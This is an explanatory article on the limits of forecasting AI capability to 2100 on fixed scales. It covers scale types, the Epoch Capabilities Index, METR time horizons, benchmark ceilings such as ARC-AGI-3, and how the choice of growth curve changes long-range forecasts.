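# Forecasting AI capability to 2100 on a fixed scale: the limits of extrapolation and the record of forecasters

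## What a forecast of AI capability to 2100 assumes

Some long-range forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) use a fixed scale, meaning a measure of ability with a set bottom and top, such as 0 to 100 or levels 1 to 10. The forecaster scores today's AI, picks the score it will have in some final year (the endpoint), and draws a steady path between the two. One existing scale with a set top is the Technological Richter Scale, which grades a technology by how much it changes society.

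### An invented example

In a made-up example, a panel rates AI at level 3 on a ten-level scale in 2026, and a forecaster expects it to reach level 10 in 2100. A straight line between those two points rises seven levels in 74 years, or one level every 10.6 years. It passes through 5.3 in 2050 and 7.6 in 2075.

The figure of 10.6 years comes from dividing one choice by another, not from measuring how fast AI improves. Extrapolation extends a pattern found in past data beyond the period the data cover, so a forecaster who extrapolates measures the pace first and calculates the end date from it. If past ratings showed AI gaining a level every two years, the seven remaining levels would take 14 years and AI would reach the top in 2040.

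| Years per level | Year AI reaches level 10 | Level in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2040 | 10 |
| 5 | 2061 | 10 |
| 10.6 | 2100 | 10 |
| 20 | 2166 | 6.7 |

Keeping the 2100 endpoint fixed also has the perverse effect that fast early progress lowers the forecast rate of later progress. Suppose AI reaches level 4 by 2028, five times faster than the line. A forecaster who keeps the endpoint then has six levels left to spread over 72 years, or 12 years per level.

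The same thing happens with real scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organization RAND, cites a scale whose maximum, 100 percent, stands for the cognitive range of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 27 percent and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 57, a gain of about 12 points a year. A straight line at that pace reaches 100 in early 2029. A forecaster who instead fixed 100 for the year 2100 would have to assume about 0.6 points a year, roughly a twentieth of the observed pace. The 2029 forecast is weak because it rests on only two models and because GPT-5's missing points include basic abilities, such as long-term memory, that may come more slowly, but unlike the 2100 date, it is based on some data.

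### The starting point in December 2026

Today's AI is hard to sum up in one score. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians confirmed all 17 million lines of it with several proof-checking programs the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The same month, Hong (2026) tried the two strongest public models on ordinary work from the research organization Epoch AI, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch's standard for its employees. Their predecessors had averaged 65 percent on such tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).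 Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges the newest Claude model "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Mollick defines as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work and most of what people do in their jobs.

### Four assumptions behind the line

The straight line from 3 to 10 is valid only if every level is the same size, the top has a definite meaning, the rate holds steady, and nothing interrupts progress for 74 years.

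Dividing 74 years by seven levels treats the step from level 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, but people who build real scales don't promise equal steps. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, with five levels each. Its experts put the AI of November 2024 at level 2 or 3 on all nine. The OECD explains that this is partly because it used steps AI had already taken as the lower levels and steps still ahead as the upper ones. A rating of 3 therefore depends in part on where the experts set the boundaries between levels, and they did not always set them consistently across scales. Hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts, goes away at level 5 on the knowledge scale, while the related skill of critically evaluating knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale.

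Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework defines its levels by human performance. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes level 4 as starting at the 99th percentile of skilled adults and level 5 as outperforming 100 percent of humans. These thresholds are close in percentile terms, but the difference in ability between them could be almost any size, because the best person alive may be slightly or vastly better than someone at the 99th percentile, depending on the task.

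These two frameworks also have different top levels. The OECD's scale ends at parity with people, since an AI at level 5 can replicate every aspect of a human ability, while DeepMind's ends above all humans. "AI reaches the top in 2100" is therefore a different prediction on each scale, and on the OECD's it leaves open whether AI has just matched humans or passed them long before. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), runs into this problem when it rates both a future with AGI and one with superintelligence from 1 to 5, because the scale has no number for anything beyond human level.

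The top of the scale must also stay fixed until 2100. The OECD still describes its indicators as a beta version and asks researchers for corrections. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that DeepMind's framework has no set procedure for revising its levels or its choice of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score AI models. Benchmark scores also flatten near the maximum, even if the ability they measure keeps improving.

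A single score also has to combine many abilities. Sarma and colleagues describe the objection that AI has no single underlying dimension to track and that nobody agrees on how to add up its strengths and weaknesses. In their example, a system that beats humans in 80 percent of domains may be very close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on the other 20 percent. That system might get an 8 on the invented scale, but a forecaster could learn little from the score about how long the rest will take.

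Forecasters do not agree on a steady rate of progress even for the next few years. In an OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues describe four courses that AI could take to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They considered all four plausible on the evidence up to October 2025 and declined to give probabilities. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* likewise sorts its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. The OECD paper's stalled scenario already looks outdated. In it, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and can manage "some university level mathematics," but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 13 months after the paper's cutoff for evidence.

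The straight line's pace of 10.6 years per level depends on its endpoint, so the forecaster needs an independent reason to expect level 10 in 2100 and not in 2050 or 2200. This holds even if the pace is only an average and fast and slow decades might even out. If it is an average, the line also no longer predicts scores for the years in between, because an average pace over 74 years is compatible with almost any score in 2050.

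A trend can also break suddenly, even if its rate has not drifted. AI as a named field dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so the forecast covers a longer period than the field has existed. That history includes several "AI winters," periods when research slowed and lay dormant. Sarma and colleagues think another winter remains plausible and list possible causes, including a technical plateau, tight credit, a shortage of computing power and a public backlash. Progress has stalled in other technologies too. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound. Someone who looked only at the speeds from those thirty years could not have foreseen the plateau.

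The trend can also break upward. If AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, years of progress could happen in months, and the straight line would be far too low. Sarma and colleagues note more generally that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. The invented forecast can be right only if neither occurs before 2100, or if their effects cancel out.

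### Scores, dates and probabilities

Not every forecast of AI has this form. People forecast at least three different things, and the demands on the forecaster differ a good deal:

- **A score in a given year:** "AI will be at level 10 in 2100."
- **The year AI crosses a threshold:** "AI will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047."
- **The probability of crossing a threshold by a given year:** "There is a 60 percent chance that AI will do so by 2060."

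Forecasting a score requires the most assumptions because it depends on a working scale. Each level must have a meaning, the distances between levels must be comparable, and the rating must still make sense decades later. Forecasting a date requires only one well-defined event. For example, almost anyone can check whether an AI has proved a particular theorem, but a panel would have to judge whether AI is "at 5.3" in 2050.

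If someone knew the best AI's score in every future year, and that score never fell, they could work out when AI would reach any threshold. It would reach level 7, for example, in the first year its score was 7 or more. The date of one threshold is not enough to work out the scores in other years. A forecaster who is certain that AI will reach level 10 in 2100 still knows nothing about 2050 except that the score will be below 10, and has to assume a shape for the path to fill in the years between.

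A forecast of AI's level in 2100 can be correct even if it assumes the wrong rate of progress. Three of the four rates in the table above put AI at level 10 in 2100, although they reach it up to 60 years apart. A forecast of "level 10 in 2100" would be correct in all three cases, but it would leave out when AI reaches that level, which is what most people want to know.

A weakness of dates is that they depend heavily on the exact threshold. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, the point when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For full automation of labor, the point when every occupation could be fully automated, the median was 2116. The medians are 69 years apart even though the two definitions sound similar. A date alone also doesn't show how sure the forecaster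 is, since someone who answers 2047 might be astonished by 2060 or might be nearly guessing.

A forecast given as a probability includes the forecaster's uncertainty. It still needs a clear threshold, but the forecaster doesn't have to commit to a particular path or an exact year. It can also be scored in ways that a single date can't.

### How to score a forecast

Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. In the invented example it is 74 years. With a longer lead time, more can go wrong with the forecast, and it takes longer to find out whether it was right.

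Forecasters also need a baseline to compare their forecasts with, meaning a simple rule that takes no insight to apply, such as "no change" or "the trend continues." An elaborate forecast that does worse than such rules adds nothing. In the invented example, "no change" puts AI at level 3 in 2100, and continuing a trend of one level every two years puts it at the top of the scale from 2040 on.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the events given an 80 percent chance happen. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a place where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

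The Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing wet days from dry ones. On a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Always answering 50 percent earns 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

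A recent survey supplies real numbers. In 2025, Sarma and colleagues report, a quarter of the experts in one survey gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and the Riemann hypothesis is one of them. Counting Alpöge and Claude's proof as a yes, the scores are:

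- 81 percent: (0.81 − 1)² = 0.036
- 30 percent: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The experts who said 30 percent scored worse on this question than a forecast of 50 percent would have. That does not make them bad forecasters, since events with a 30 percent chance should happen three times in ten. Scoring questions early also makes high probabilities look more accurate than they are. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "yes" in any year before then but can't resolve "no" until 2040 is over, so the early results will be mostly yeses.

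A worse problem for forecasts of AGI is that, as Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody has a track record on them, because AGI has not happened. They add that good calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. One remedy is to check a long forecast at points along the way, but this reveals little if the forecast rises slowly on a coarse scale. The invented forecast has AI reaching level 4 in the second half of 2036. If the panel awards only whole levels, the forecast matches the "no change" baseline for the first ten years, and only faster progress could prove it wrong in that time.

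## Whether AI capability can be measured on a fixed scale

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

A panel that moves AI from level 3 to level 4 has ranked the later systems above the earlier ones. The type of scale determines whether it has also measured how far apart they are. An ordinal scale gives only the order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner in second place may be a hundredth of a second or ten minutes behind the winner. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one unit means the same amount everywhere, but the zero point is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as long as another.

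These types of scale differ in how freely people can relabel their values without losing information. On an ordinal scale, any new labels will do if they keep the order. On an interval scale, people may multiply every number by the same positive constant and then add a constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, they may only multiply, as when they convert meters to feet.

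"Steady growth" can mean growth by the same amount in each period, which requires at least an interval scale. Suppose a panel rates AI at 3, 4, 5 and 6 in four successive decades. If the levels are only ranks, a second panel could just as correctly rate the same four states of technology 3, 4, 6 and 10. The first panel would report steady progress and the second an acceleration, and no fact about AI could show which was right. This can't happen with temperature, because anything that warms by a steady 1°C a year also warms by a steady 1.8°F a year.

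Growth by a constant percentage is meaningful only on a ratio scale. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is a 100 percent increase in Celsius but only a 36 percent increase in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68. In the invented forecast of one level every 10.6 years, every level counts as an equal step, so the forecast is meaningful only if the ten levels form at least an interval scale.

### From a test score to capability

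AI researchers have many numerical measures, but none is clearly an interval scale of capability. Inferring capability from a test score takes two steps, first from the score to the skill behind it and then from that skill to whatever people care about.

A model that solves 40 problems out of 100 has solved twice as many as a model that solves 20, but it doesn't necessarily have twice the skill. Problems differ in difficulty, so going from 20 to 30 percent may take much less improvement than going from 85 to 95. A model that scores zero usually has some skill, and a full score rarely means complete mastery.

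Scores can also rise without a matching rise in skill. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, thinks this happened with its first two benchmarks, in which the test taker infers a rule from a few colored grids. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids as plain numbers, in a prompt that did not mention the benchmark or its colors. The model still used the benchmark's color code in its reasoning, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The foundation concludes that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, whether or not anyone intended it.

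Using an AI's skill to predict the outcomes people care about is even less reliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. METR (2026) warns that doubling this length does not double the amount of work AI can automate, partly because failures on longer tasks may take people more time to fix. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. For such work, an improvement from 50 to 80 percent may be worth almost nothing, while one from 97 to 99 percent may be worth a great deal.

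A forecaster can conclude that one model is probably better than another if higher scores generally go with more skill, and more skill with more of what people want. To conclude that it is 50 percent better, or that progress has slowed by half, the forecaster needs a nearly exact law relating scores to skill, and another relating skill to what people want. Such laws exist for some human abilities. A typist who manages 80 words a minute is twice as fast as one who manages 40, because words per minute is what people mean by typing speed, but it doesn't follow that the faster typist is twice as good at writing novels.

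This argument leaves open whether AI capability has a true size that someone may one day measure. Early thermometers also disagreed, because different liquids expand unevenly as they warm. Physicists had fixed points to check them against, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, but needed a theory of heat to find a scale that did not depend on the liquid. AI does not yet have such fixed points or a comparable theory, so the distances on its scales depend on their builders' choices.

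### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one open-ended number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the **capability** of an AI model. Each model has one value of C for all benchmarks.
- D is the **difficulty** of a benchmark, which equals the capability a model needs to score 50 percent.
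- α is the benchmark's **discrimination**, meaning how steeply scores rise as capability passes D. A benchmark with high discrimination separates models well, but only over a narrow range.
- σ is the **link function**, the curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues use the logistic curve, which is S-shaped.

The approach resembles item response theory, a method for analyzing exams taken by people, but uses whole benchmarks in place of single questions. C, D and α are not observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. There are 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark.

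Take a benchmark with α = 1 and D = 0, and five models whose capabilities rise in equal steps of 2:

| Capability (C) | Score | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | |
| −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 98% | 10 points |

The scores rise slowly, then surge, then stall, although capability rose by the same amount each time. Extending a straight line through the middle three scores gives 126 percent for the next one.

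Epoch AI's published scores show this in real models. The table below compares three models, spaced about ten ECI points apart, on two mathematics benchmarks. OTIS Mock AIME imitates a contest for high school students, and FrontierMath is much harder.

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 7% | 1% |
| Grok-3 mini (high) | 140 | 78% | 6% |
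| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | 87% | 25% |

On the easier benchmark, scores rose 71 percentage points over the first ten ECI points and 9 over the next ten. On the harder one, they rose 5 and then 19. A forecaster with only one of these benchmarks would conclude that progress in mathematics had nearly stopped if it was the easier one, or that it was taking off if it was the harder one. Individual models' scores are noisy (other models with an ECI near 140 scored between 60 and 77 percent on the contest problems), but the pattern fits the S-curve for an easy and a hard test.

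The units of C are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty preserves the gaps between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also leaves the scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which they did using WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On their scale, GPT-5 is at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI adjusted the same kind of scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

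If these were the only free choices, the ECI would be an interval scale, like temperature. But the link function is also a choice, and it determines the size of the intervals. On the logistic curve with α = 1, improving from 50 to 60 percent takes 0.41 units of capability, while improving from 85 to 95 percent takes 1.21 units, three times as much. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, on which the two improvements are equal. The logistic curve explained 86.4 percent of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8 percent, and the two predicted scores held back from the fit about equally well. Both rank models the same way on any one benchmark, apart from ties at the extremes, but they give different distances between models.

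### The same progress as a straight line and as an exponential

METR's task time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. It looks more concrete than an index because it is measured in minutes and hours, and it has a true zero. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR averages their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, experts estimate them. An AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

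METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve:

success rate = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and a horizon of one hour, the AI succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

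This formula has the same form as the ECI's. The logarithm of the horizon takes the place of capability, and the logarithm of the task's length takes the place of difficulty. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so each equal step in capability multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Ho and colleagues tested how well the two measures line up and found a close fit (R² = 0.85) with this conversion, which gives the horizon in minutes:

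time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

| Capability (C) | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25 seconds |
| 1.5 | 2.6 minutes |
| 2.0 | 16 minutes |
| 2.5 | 1 hour 44 minutes |

Each half-unit rise in C multiplies the horizon by about 6.3. If C rises steadily, a chart of C shows a straight line and a chart of the horizon shows an exponential, although both describe the same models improving at about the same rate. A reader might expect gradual change from the first chart and very rapid change from the second. Both charts are accurate in their own units, but the data can't show which units measure capability itself.

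If an AI that handles tasks twice as long were twice as capable, the time horizon would be linear in capability. METR estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. On a linear scale, that 426-minute gain is a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is an odd result. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings. If GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of about 3 seconds, Opus 4.5 was some 12.5 doublings above it, and Opus 4.6 added only about a tenth to that distance.

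The exact figures are very uncertain. In January 2026, METR gave Opus 4.5's time horizon a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out publicly available tasks. Whatever the exact figures are, each doubling adds as many hours to the time horizon as all earlier progress combined.

One reply is that hours are the right unit, because employers pay for work by the hour and an AI that can take on a day-long task may be worth far more than one that can take on a morning's work. This makes the horizon a reasonable ratio scale, but only for the length of tasks of a certain type. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when AI had to operate a computer by sight than on its software tasks, and it put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A task's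 length also depends on who does it, so the same AI would have a different horizon if different people were timed. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and top engineers would be faster than the professionals it hired.

Another explanation for the exponential is that it reflects how the time people need rises with difficulty, more than how AI improves. If each step up in difficulty multiplies that time, an AI that climbs the steps at a steady pace will show exponential growth when measured in human hours. A doctoral student writing a proof may be able to finish problems thousands of times longer than a child doing sums can, but few people would say the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. People may have poor intuitions about such large ratios, however, so this does not prove that the logarithm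 of those hours is the true scale.

### What a fixed top does

Scores on a fixed scale also flatten near the maximum, even if the ability behind them keeps improving. This is called the ceiling effect, and the practical ceiling may be lower than the official one. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, GPT-4o reached 88.7 in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93 percent are impossible without cheating. Someone who extrapolated those scores would have been forecasting how quickly models approach a limit set by errors in the test.

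Near the ceiling, a score also becomes less informative. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of FrontierMath's hardest tier. A score of 50 percent there would put an AI model's ECI at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 percent would put it at 176, give or take 4. The exact numbers depend on simplified assumptions, but any S-curve has this property, because on its flat part a wide range of abilities produces almost the same score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on that tier, even further along the flat part.

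ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly AI can reach the top of a scale. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as a set of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and counted how many actions they needed. An AI reaches the top of the scale by matching that human baseline in games it has never seen. At launch, people could solve every game, and the best AI models scored below 1 percent.

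Someone who had treated this as a fixed scale and assumed a score of 100 percent by 2100 would have forecast a gain of about 1.3 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent about six months later, but the score depends heavily on the setup. On the foundation's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. An adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent on the official setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

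Both setups are defensible. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare companies fairly, and it expects a future AGI to cope with the standard conditions. OpenAI argues that every benchmark measures the technical setup along with the model. This disagreement is a problem for a long forecast because GPT-6 Astra's best score is either 63 or almost 100, depending on how much the model is allowed to remember.

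ARC-AGI-3 scores also can't show how far a model has gone past the top of the scale. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6 percent on the adapted setup while using, on average, 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. A later model that needed only a tenth of the human actions could gain at most 1.4 more points. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Instead, it found that results were close to all or nothing, and once a leading model understood a game, it played about as efficiently as people or better. If other abilities arrive in the same way, their scores will stay near the bottom of a scale for a while, then jump to near the top and stay there.

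ARC Prize does not regard a full score on its benchmark as proof of AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as a moving target that requires new versions of the benchmark, and it is already considering what the next one should test. The first version lasted from 2019 to 2024, the second came out in March 2025 and the third in March 2026. A forecast to 2100 on a fixed scale would need one version to last 74 years.

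Level-based schemes seem to avoid this by defining their top level in general terms rather than by a set of tasks. The OECD's top level, level 5, is parity with people, which does not go out of date when a particular benchmark does. But level 5 would include both an AI that matches a good physician and one that cures diseases no physician understands.

Google DeepMind's top level, outperforming all humans, moves the boundary higher but doesn't remove the problem. In chess, a computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997. Today's programs would easily beat that computer, but a scale that stops at "better than every human" puts them all at the same level. Because this level has no upper limit, a forecaster can use it to predict when AI will outperform all humans, but not by how much in 2100. The level also has no width from which to calculate a pace. Adding a level 6 later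 would help, but the "top of the scale" in the old forecast would then be an intermediate level.

### The case for an open-ended index

The ECI is designed to deal with benchmark ceilings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof" and says it can compare models that never took the same test. It does this by linking overlapping results. An old model and a middle one may share an easy benchmark, while the middle model and a new one share a hard benchmark. The middle model connects the other two, much as a common opponent lets chess players who never met receive comparable ratings. Neither benchmark alone could separate all the models, because the earliest GPT models would all score zero on the hard one and the newest models would all get nearly everything right on the easy one.

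There is good evidence that the resulting ranking is meaningful. Ho and colleagues found that it broadly matched people's experience of using the models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a model's capability number explained on average about 81 percent of the variation. The results also did not depend on a few benchmarks. When the researchers refitted the index 100 times, removing some benchmarks at random each time, the best models' capability rose by between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95 percent of cases, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included. This is enough for many purposes. For example, a government needs only a ranking and some dates to tell whether open models have caught up with last year's best closed ones.

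Even the order of models has exceptions, because one number can't show how a model's skills vary. Several Claude models did better than their capability number predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The index can therefore rank one model above another that is better at a particular task. Epoch AI also notes that a model's ECI may shift slightly when new results for other models are added.

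A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Even a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and removing them makes it steeper, so it drops to 50 percent success at a shorter task length. Fitting curves with the same steepness for every model avoids this flaw. Among the alternatives METR tested, this method also best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

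Epoch AI describes its index, the ECI, as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. Epoch says that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, for example, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The claim about impressiveness is hard to reconcile with a result from the model behind the index. In a version that included older data, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61, which makes the second jump more than one and a half times the first. Ho and colleagues report that many people found the second jump less impressive. They suggest that people had got used to the models released in between, and that the estimates for older models rest on few data. Both explanations are plausible, but accepting them leaves no independent evidence that equal steps on the index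 are equal steps in ability. The same difficulty affects the dispute over whether AI progress accelerated in 2024.

An index without a maximum still needs sufficiently difficult tests. Ho and colleagues think their model overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few AI models have scored well on them and most results lie on the flat bottom of the curve. METR's time horizon has no upper limit in theory, and METR says there is a good argument that AGI's would be infinite, but none of its roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says METR is working to raise that ceiling, but its move to a larger set of tasks had already slightly changed what it was estimating. A score for 2100 would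 have to come from tests that nobody has written yet, linked to today's tests through every generation of models in between.

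## How the choice of curve decides the answer for 2100

Even with an ideal scale and exact scores for every past AI model, a forecaster would have to choose a functional form, the type of curve to extend to 2100. Four forms are common in AI forecasts. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years from now and a is today's score. The forecaster estimates the other constants from past data.

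- **Linear:** y = a + bt. The score rises by the same amount, b, every year.
- **Exponential:** y = a·e^(rt). The score rises by the same percentage every year and doubles every 0.69/r years.
- **Logistic:** y = K / (1 + c·e^(−rt)). This is the S-curve that links capability to test scores in the ECI, here with time on the horizontal axis. The yearly gain peaks halfway up, then shrinks as the score approaches a ceiling, K.
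- **Hyperbolic:** y = a / (1 − t/T). This is the simplest curve that grows faster than an exponential. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the score becomes infinite after T years.

Suppose a score stands at 1 in 2026 and is growing at a rate of 5 percent a year. All four curves can start from that point with the same slope. If the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10, they continue like this:

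| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2031 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 2046 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 | infinite |
| 2100 | 4.7 | 40 | 8.7 | no value |

After one year, the four forecasts are the same to two decimal places. After five years, the exponential and logistic forecasts still match to two decimal places. By 2100, the exponential forecast is nearly nine times the straight-line one, and the hyperbola gives no forecast after 2046.

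A long record can rule out some curves. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), covered models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted their time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. A logistic curve is harder to rule out because its early part is almost exactly exponential.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

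Let E be the exponential that a logistic curve follows at the start, and K the curve's ceiling. Then:

logistic value = E / (1 + E/K)

The table compares two logistic curves that start out along the same exponential but have ceilings of 100 and 10,000.

| Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 (1% below) | 0.9999 (0.01% below) |
| 10 | 9.1 (9% below) | 9.99 (0.1% below) |
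| 100 | 50 (50% below) | 99 (1% below) |
| 1,000 | 91 (91% below) | 909 (9% below) |
| no limit | 100 | 10,000 |

If the present level is 1, the two curves differ by about 1 percent today but will end up differing by a factor of a hundred. A forecaster would need measurements accurate to better than 1 percent to tell them apart now.

A logistic curve lies below the exponential it follows early on by exactly the percentage of its ceiling it has already reached. If measurements are accurate only to within 20 percent, a forecaster will struggle to see any bend before the curve reaches 20 percent of its ceiling. By then it is only two of its early doubling times from half its ceiling, or eight months for something that doubles every four months.

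Measurements of AI are much rougher than that. METR's larger set of tasks narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but the upper end is still 2.3 times the estimate. Errors on single models partly cancel out across a long series, so the trend is known better than any one point on it. But the bend would first appear in the newest models, which are few and have the widest intervals. METR did not fit a logistic curve partly because, with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes," or ceilings. It also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

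Sometimes a forecaster knows the ceiling from another source. A percentage can't go above 100, and no spacecraft will travel faster than light. Someone could fit an S-curve that levels off at 10 on the invented ten-level scale, but that ceiling comes from how the scale was designed and doesn't show that AI has a limit there.

### How a small error in the rate compounds

With a straight line, an error of 10 percent in the yearly gain makes the total gain wrong by 10 percent, however long the forecast. With an exponential, an error in the growth rate compounds, so the forecast gets proportionally further off each year. Over 74 years, or 888 months, a quantity that doubles every four months doubles 222 times, and one that doubles every seven months doubles about 127 times. The two forecasts differ by 95 doublings, a factor of about 4 × 10^28.

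Both rates are realistic readings of METR's data. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the fitted data go:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Doublings in 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 138 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 207 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 305 |

The estimated doubling time also depends on the set of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older set and 131 days on its newer one, although most of the models were the same.

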